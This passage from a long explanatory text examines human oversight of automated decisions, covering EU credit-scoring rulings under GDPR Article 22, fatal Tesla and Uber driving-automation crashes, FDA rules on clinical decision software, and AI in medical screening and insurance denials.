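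The EU court rejected it in December 2023. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have owed her none of the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The court avoided this by treating the score itself as the decision. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

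The judges did not define how strongly a lender must draw on the score. A lender that automatically rejects everyone below a certain score clearly meets the test. One that also examines income and savings, and often lends to people with poor scores, probably doesn't. The scoring company may not know how a lender uses its scores, and the borrower can rarely find out. The ruling did not ban credit scores, but left a German court to decide whether national law validly authorised them under one of Article 22's exceptions.

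The same reasoning could apply to public agencies. If an official stops a family's payments only because a model has flagged the family, the flag is arguably the decision. The ruling is harder to apply to an official who uses the flag only to choose which files to open and then examines the evidence, even if the choice of files is discriminatory.

In February 2025 the court explained what people can demand once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. For example, she might be told that she would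 have passed if she had lived at the same address for three years instead of one.

A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Loomis had no comparable procedure in Wisconsin. This kind of explanation could also have exposed the error in Robodebt, since anyone told that the department had assumed equal pay every fortnight could have seen why the debt was wrong.

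### The British and European revisions

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most personal data, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to let software make a significant decision. But they must tell the person about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and have a human intervene if she wants. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

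The new rules, in force since February 2026, make it easier to automate decisions that are simple and usually right. They also put more of the burden on the people affected to notice mistakes and object. Many people given wrongful debts under Robodebt and MiDAS never saw the first letter or could not find the evidence they needed. A right to human intervention helps such people much less than having an official check the facts before demanding money.

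The EU is considering smaller changes through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The proposal would have reworded Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal also loosened the contract exception. For example, if a bank used software to decide on small loans, a customer could not successfully argue that automation was unnecessary because a clerk could read the applications. In another paper, EDRi warned that such changes would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

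National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. Their first compromise draft appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note to the delegations, confirms that the second draft kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But that draft moved a version of the contract change into a recital, an explanatory passage that courts use to interpret the law. Under this recital, automation can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made another way. The bank could therefore give its customer much the same answer under either text. The June draft left both the article and the recital unchanged, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

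The governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until the two agree and the amendments take effect, the existing Article 22 and the court's broad reading of what counts as a decision still apply.

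## 2016 to 2025: drivers asked to supervise their cars

A driver whose car steers itself may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake and correct it, whereas someone who contests an automated credit decision can spend weeks gathering evidence. After several fatal crashes, investigators, prosecutors and juries had to decide how much to blame the driver who had failed to supervise the car.

### Who watches the road

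SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may warn her or brake briefly in an emergency. The other levels divide the work between driver and car as follows.

| Level | What the software does | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the software can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
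| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, possibly with no warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Software | Driver, when the software asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Software | Software |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Software | Software |

If a burst tyre is lying in the lane, the driver of a level 2 car must see it and steer around it, even if the software gives no warning. She is on the loop for the whole journey. The driver of a level 3 car may be reading, and the software must either avoid the tyre or alert her to take over early enough for her to avoid it. She is out of the loop until that alert, and then she has to start driving.

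A level 2 car may steer perfectly for hours, so a driver can easily mistake it for a more capable system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, observed in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that engineers understand the limits of partial automation but the driving public may not.

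### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles an hour on a four-lane road near Williston, Florida. The driver had switched on Autopilot, a level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. A truck coming the other way turned left across the road, and the Tesla driver did not brake or steer. The car went under the trailer, which tore off the roof and killed him. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, though the truck was turning for only part of that time.

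Autopilot had not broken down. Tesla had not designed it to detect crossing traffic, and none of the manufacturers that regulators contacted had designed their emergency brakes to do so either. Tesla told owners in the manual to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let them switch it on almost anywhere with detectable lane markings, including this road, which had junctions and private driveways.

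The car monitored the driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the sensor detected his hands for 25 seconds of that time. The car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded a chime six times. He always touched the wheel before the warnings escalated further, and once nearly six minutes passed between alerts without the car detecting his hands. The NTSB considered steering wheel force a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

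The NTSB concluded that the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention probably caused the crash. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage for so long. Police ticketed the truck driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

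Tesla made the warnings come sooner and blocked automatic steering for up to an hour after three warnings, but drivers could still use it on unsuitable roads. In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his car hit a truck's trailer while Autopilot was engaged (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*).

### Tempe, 2018

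Uber was testing modified Volvos in Tempe, Arizona, with software meant to do all the driving on mapped routes. The software was unfinished, so an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much as a level 2 driver would. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when one of the cars approached at about 44 miles an hour. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's data.

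| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detects her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicts that she will stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between those two predictions |
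| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicts that she will stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Finds her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Finds her fully in the car's path and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

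The sensors tracked Herzberg until the collision. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take control, but no alarm told her that the delay had begun. If hard braking could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car would brake hard. If it couldn't, the car would sound an alarm and slow gradually, and Uber relied on the operator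 to brake hard to soften the impact.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

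Uber had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It rarely checked the video of its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

Uber also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than ten miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

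The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### The moral crumple zone

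In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, could explain outcomes like this. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) includes the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, the problem Bainbridge had described in process plants.

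The Tempe crash partly fits this theory. Vasquez was the only person convicted, though she had no say in removing the second operator, disabling the Volvo's brakes or adding the one-second delay. But it is hard to call her conviction misplaced, because she could have put her phone away and would then probably have had time to act. The theory is more useful for explaining why no one else was convicted. Her inattention was on video, while Uber's failings came from many separate decisions by people who weren't in the car.

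At Williston, the driver had chosen to use Autopilot on a road where Tesla did not recommend it, and he could have braked at any time. But he could not control how long Autopilot would keep running while he was inattentive. The NTSB attributed the crash partly to that design, but NHTSA found no defect, so Tesla had no legal duty to change it. In both crashes, much of the blame went to the person who had the last chance to prevent the accident but little influence over how hard it would be to prevent.

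### The Benavides verdict

A jury divided the responsibility differently in a case about an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. Carrier Management (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In its defence, Tesla emphasised that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

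In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that jurors decided the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped enable McGee's inattention. They ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, and calls the verdict the first major win for plaintiffs in an Autopilot wrongful-death case.

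This result counts against a strong version of Elish's claim, since the driver did not take all the blame in place of the manufacturer. Part of the reason is probably that a civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a company, whereas the criminal court in Arizona had only Vasquez before it.

The verdict may still be overturned. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, but Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the court to reject any duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. A manufacturers' association argued that the verdict would punish carmakers for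 failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

The victims' side replied in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

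### How long drivers need to resume control

Designers of automated cars need to know how long people usually take to resume driving. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) describes an experiment in which 26 people rode in a simulated automated car at 70 miles an hour and took over when it asked them to, with no danger present. They took about four and a half seconds on average if they had been watching the road, and about six if they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

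Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, many of them with a hazard ahead, and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering was stable again. Volunteers in a simulator also expect something to happen, so drivers on a long, dull journey may well be slower.

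Level 2 drivers often get no request to take over, as at Williston. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) tested how well drivers on a track supervise a car whose steering is highly reliable. After about half an hour, the car approached a stationary obstacle that it would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. Like the students who followed wrong instructions in Skitka's flight experiment, they had the information they needed.

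### New requirements for carmakers

The Williston investigators recommended that manufacturers find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention. Some manufacturers had begun using cameras, and the 2018 Cadillac CT6 tracked the position of the driver's head with infrared light. The NTSB noted a new European rule that required lane-keeping systems to warn drivers after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and switch off after a minute. Since July 2024, the EU has required new car models to warn drivers who look away for too long. A camera would probably have caught Vasquez looking away, but it can't detect whether a driver who is watching the road understands that the car won't brake.

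UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It initially limited them to 60 kilometres an hour and to roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. A later amendment allowed speeds up to 130. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, using signs such as eye movements or use of the controls. When it reaches the limits of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over and escalates the warning if the driver doesn't respond.

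The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts a fallback manoeuvre, except after a severe fault. In this manoeuvre, it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Most drivers in the experiments needed less than ten seconds, but not all did, and a car that stops in a motorway lane is itself a danger. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, whereas Uber's design in Tempe relied on the operator to act.

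In the United States, by contrast, NHTSA ordered companies in June 2021 to report serious crashes in which a level 2 system or a more advanced one had been operating within 30 seconds of the impact. In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes of level 2 cars, 273 of them Teslas. These counts can't be used to compare the cars' safety, because they don't account for how far people drove with the systems on. Tesla also collects crash data from its cars automatically, while some other manufacturers often learn of a crash only if someone tells them. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and no longer requiring them to report some less serious level 2 crashes.

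NHTSA also changed its view of Autopilot. In December 2023, after a two-year NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The company did not accept the agency's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent warnings, extra checks on drivers using automatic steering, and suspensions for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued and drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part.

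## 2016 to 2026: software that advises doctors and insurers

A doctor can often check a computer's recommendation against the patient's records before acting on it, while a driver supervising a car has no time for such a check. In the United States, the opportunity to check helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software.

### When advice becomes a medical device

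The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA (2026) lists four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published treatment guidelines.
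- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The last condition makes human review part of the test for whether software is regulated, but it concerns what the developer intends and makes possible, so software can meet it even if doctors in a busy clinic accept every recommendation without checking further. FDA recommends that developers describe the method, data and validation results in plain language, and tell the doctor when patient information is missing. It says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it doesn't generally ask developers to measure how often doctors notice a wrong recommendation.

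FDA spent years deciding how to interpret these conditions. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, an earlier draft would have spared some software for medical conditions that weren't serious. The final version, published in September 2022, omitted that policy and interpreted the exemption much more narrowly. Software that listed possible treatments could qualify, but software that recommended a single treatment, gave a risk score or advised on an urgent decision could not. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA justified this by citing automation bias, reasoning that a doctor is more likely to accept a single answer as correct than to choose uncritically from a list.

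Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that some of these limits had no basis in the statute and discouraged useful products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA replaced the guidance in January 2026 without asking for public comment beforehand. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger, quotes the agency's commissioner as saying the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

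FDA still considers software that gives one specific answer to be a device. But the agency now says it won't enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The table below applies both versions to some of FDA's examples, assuming the software meets any condition not at issue.

| What the software does | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
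| Lists treatments for a diagnosed heart rhythm disorder | Exempt | Exempt |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Regulated | Device, but no enforcement |
| Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours | Regulated | Regulated |
| Drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Regulated | Device, but no enforcement |
| Drafts a diagnosis from the image itself | Regulated | Regulated |
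| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Regulated | Regulated |

Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA can withdraw this leniency at any time, and that developers don't know how far ahead a prediction must reach to qualify for it. In FDA's examples, a 90-day prediction of death after a lung transplant qualifies and a 24-hour prediction doesn't, but the examples don't settle whether a one-week prediction would.

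The new policy also depends on the software's judgment, which the doctor is supposed to be checking. If the software wrongly presents one diagnosis as the only plausible one, nothing on the screen shows the doctor that there should have been two. In 2026, FDA kept its definition of automation bias but dropped the passage linking that bias to single answers.

The agency also relaxed its advice on explanations. Developers can now summarise their "general approach" and need not always describe the program's logic. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this change for companies with complex or secret methods. A doctor who reads that a model learned from the records of older men can see that it may not suit a young woman, but may still be unable to work out why it rated a particular patient as high risk.

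### Diagnosis without a specialist

FDA has also authorised software whose results no specialist has to review. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It could not qualify for the Cures Act exemption because it analyses images. FDA authorised it in April 2018 for adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with the disease. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to return for screening in 12 months, according to CLP's *FDA Clears AI-Based Device to Detect Diabetes-Related Eye Problems*.

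Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff photographed the participants' eyes after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same eyes, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images. The researchers could compare the software's answer with the specialists' grading for 819 people.

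| | Specialists found more than mild disease | Specialists did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected it | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, here 173 of 198, or 87.4 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 89.5 percent. The headline figures of 87.2 percent for sensitivity and 90.7 percent for specificity come from a statistical model, which also corrected specificity for the deliberate recruitment of some higher-risk patients. Both exceeded the respective targets of 85 and 82.5 percent that the company had discussed with FDA, although the margin of error for sensitivity extended down to 81.8 percent.

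Forty people lacked a complete specialist grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that both measures also fell in practice when the researchers counted patients with missing or unusable images. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, so he had an interest in the result, but the outside grading makes the main figures more credible.

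The argument for leaving out the specialist is that many patients never see one. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected only 33 to 73 percent of cases by the same standard. Most of the 25 cases the software missed were less advanced, and it detected all 16 people with the most severe form of the disease.

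A specialist might have noticed other problems. The software flagged only five of the eleven people in the trial who had a feature of the optic nerve that can indicate glaucoma. It was not designed to look for glaucoma, so this was not a malfunction, but a patient told to return in 12 months could easily think her eyes were healthy.

### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an innovative but exceptional arrangement. The American Medical Association recommends that developers of autonomous systems take legal responsibility for misdiagnoses and carry insurance, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* describes a proposal by Abràmoff and others that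 would make the developer liable for errors if the clinic has used the software as intended, and the clinic responsible for using it properly. A doctor remains liable when the software only assists and she can evaluate its output herself.

A company that keeps a doctor in the loop to avoid regulation, as Crootof and colleagues described, may therefore also avoid much of the liability. This division of liability gives developers of autonomous systems a good reason to test them thoroughly, but a doctor who contributes little could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a company's mistakes.

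The law may also discourage doctors from disagreeing with software. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) discusses eight situations that legal scholars have analysed. The doctor might be liable in only two of them, when she ignores correct advice to give standard care or follows wrong advice to depart from it. Mock jurors often excused the doctor who had followed the wrong advice. Saenz and colleagues, who include Abràmoff, conclude that trusting a well-tested system should reduce a doctor's legal risk. Doctors who agree will have less reason to override the software when their own judgment differs. Few real cases have tested these predictions.

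### Changing the software after approval

IDx locked its software before the trial, so the program FDA assessed did not change during testing. Developers often want to retrain learning systems later, for example to work with a new camera. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires another application to FDA.

In December 2022, Congress gave developers an alternative called the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If FDA accepts the plan as part of an application, the developer can make those changes without applying again. FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

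In a hypothetical case, the maker of an eye-screening program wants to support a new camera. Its plan might require a test on 500 new patients, with specialists grading the images and a minimum of 87 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. Under the plan, the company could release the retrained program if it reached 89 percent on both, but not if sensitivity fell to 84 percent. A version that also looks for glaucoma would need a new application, because FDA never agreed to that change.

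Under these plans, human judgment comes earlier, when regulators choose the tests and limits. The test patients must resemble the patients clinics will later screen, or a program could pass and still do badly in practice.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, developed a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had published an independent test. Wong and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

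Given one patient with sepsis and one without, Epic's sepsis model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and Epic reported 76 to 83 percent in its own documents. At the threshold the researchers tested, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of all hospital stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

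Doctors already suspected many of these infections. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so the hospital would have had to investigate about 38 flagged patients to find each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up. A careful doctor can dismiss false alarms, but may review alerts less carefully after dozens of them. Reviewing alerts also could not help the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model never flagged, because they depended on staff continuing to look for sepsis themselves.

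Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model before using it. The medical news site STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. The judges in *Loomis* had raised a similar concern about using COMPAS scores without checking them on Wisconsin's population.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation on the 2026 guidance, Faruq and Deoras (2026) list software that warns of sepsis as a medical device because it supports an urgent decision. FDA officials could ask for evidence that such software is accurate before it goes on sale, whereas a single doctor sees too few cases to estimate how many the software misses.

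### Two studies of mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, breast X-rays for detecting cancer, and assign each one to a standard category based on how suspicious it looked. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists thought came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

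| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five radiologists, so its figures are less certain.

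A much larger Swedish trial, MASAI, found that AI improved screening. In 2021 and 2022, it randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

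The figures below come from Hernström and colleagues (2025) and Gommers and colleagues (2026). They include cancers that doctors found between screenings. The radiologists had missed some of these cancers, and others had grown since the last screening.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
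| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened while doing 44 percent fewer readings, and they recalled almost the same share of healthy women for more tests. Fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings. That drop could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the new arrangement was not meaningfully worse. Nobody yet knows whether it saves lives, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

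The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured how people behave when the software is wrong, and made it wrong in nearly a third of the later cases. The Swedish trial measured overall results with software that helped far more often than it misled. Skitka's students had shown the same pattern in simulated flights.

Whether the software helps or hurts an inexperienced radiologist depends on how often it is right. As a rough calculation, suppose that she would choose the right category for 70 percent of images working alone. (That figure is invented, since the experiment had no unaided group.) If she behaves as in the experiment, her score falls to about 62 percent when the suggestions are right 70 percent of the time, and rises to about 77 percent when they are right 95 percent of the time. The software makes no difference to her score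 when it is right about 84 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that she is equally poor at catching wrong suggestions however accurate the software is.

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every image, and the software directed second readers to the images most likely to show cancer. Some of the benefit may have come from this better use of their time. The trial therefore supports using AI to organise screening, but it doesn't show that radiologists reliably correct the software's errors. Some of the 82 cancers found between screenings may have been visible on images that a radiologist cleared because the software gave them a low score.

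### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

A doctor who always works with software may become worse at working without it, as Bainbridge had predicted for plant operators. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. Doctors there had started using AI in late 2021 to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

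The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 patients examined before, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examined after. The difference remained when they adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

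Lost skill may not fully explain this worrying result. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of another 734 patients, which was also lower than their rate before they had it. The centres were busier too, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first. Tired doctors or a different mix of patients could have lowered both later rates. The study was observational, so it can't separate these causes, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI for the whole period and then compare everyone's unaided performance.

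### Software and insurance denials

Insurers use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and whether to pay for it. A wrongful denial can leave a patient without care, but it saves the insurer money, so a reviewer employed by the insurer has less reason than the treating doctor to look for such errors.

One such program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital, by comparing her with similar patients. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older people. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth. They alleged the company relied on the predictions instead of doctors' judgment and pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the predicted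 length. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

The families also alleged that the software had a 90 percent error rate, because that share of appealed denials was reversed. The rate can't be applied to all denials, because only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, according to the complaint, and they may have had unusually strong cases. But with so few appeals, a company could profit from wrongful denials even if it lost nearly every appeal.

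In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims against UnitedHealth, ruling that the Medicare statute overrides them. The judge let the families continue to sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A promise of human judgment can therefore be legally enforceable, even where no statute lets patients sue over an algorithm. The judge did not decide whether the software had made the decisions.

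Since January 2024, the federal Medicare agency has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history and her doctor's recommendations. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. The agency explained in February 2024 that insurers may use software to help make these decisions, but can't end a patient's nursing home care solely because a program predicted that she would be ready to leave. It later proposed rules specific to AI, but left them out of the final regulation in April 2025.

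California went further with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. It bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issues. The software also can't base its output solely on data about groups of patients. Insurers can still use it to approve care automatically, which makes sense because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money while a mistaken denial may harm the patient. The law covers only insurers that California regulates, which generally leaves out Medicare Advantage and employers who pay their workers' medical costs themselves.

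A physician can sign a denial without considering the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the test or treatment. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna replied that the process did not stop anyone from getting care, because it covered routine, inexpensive services that patients had already received. SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the patient's own records and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds, but it sets no minimum time. Regulators would need insurers' internal logs to find out how long each review took.

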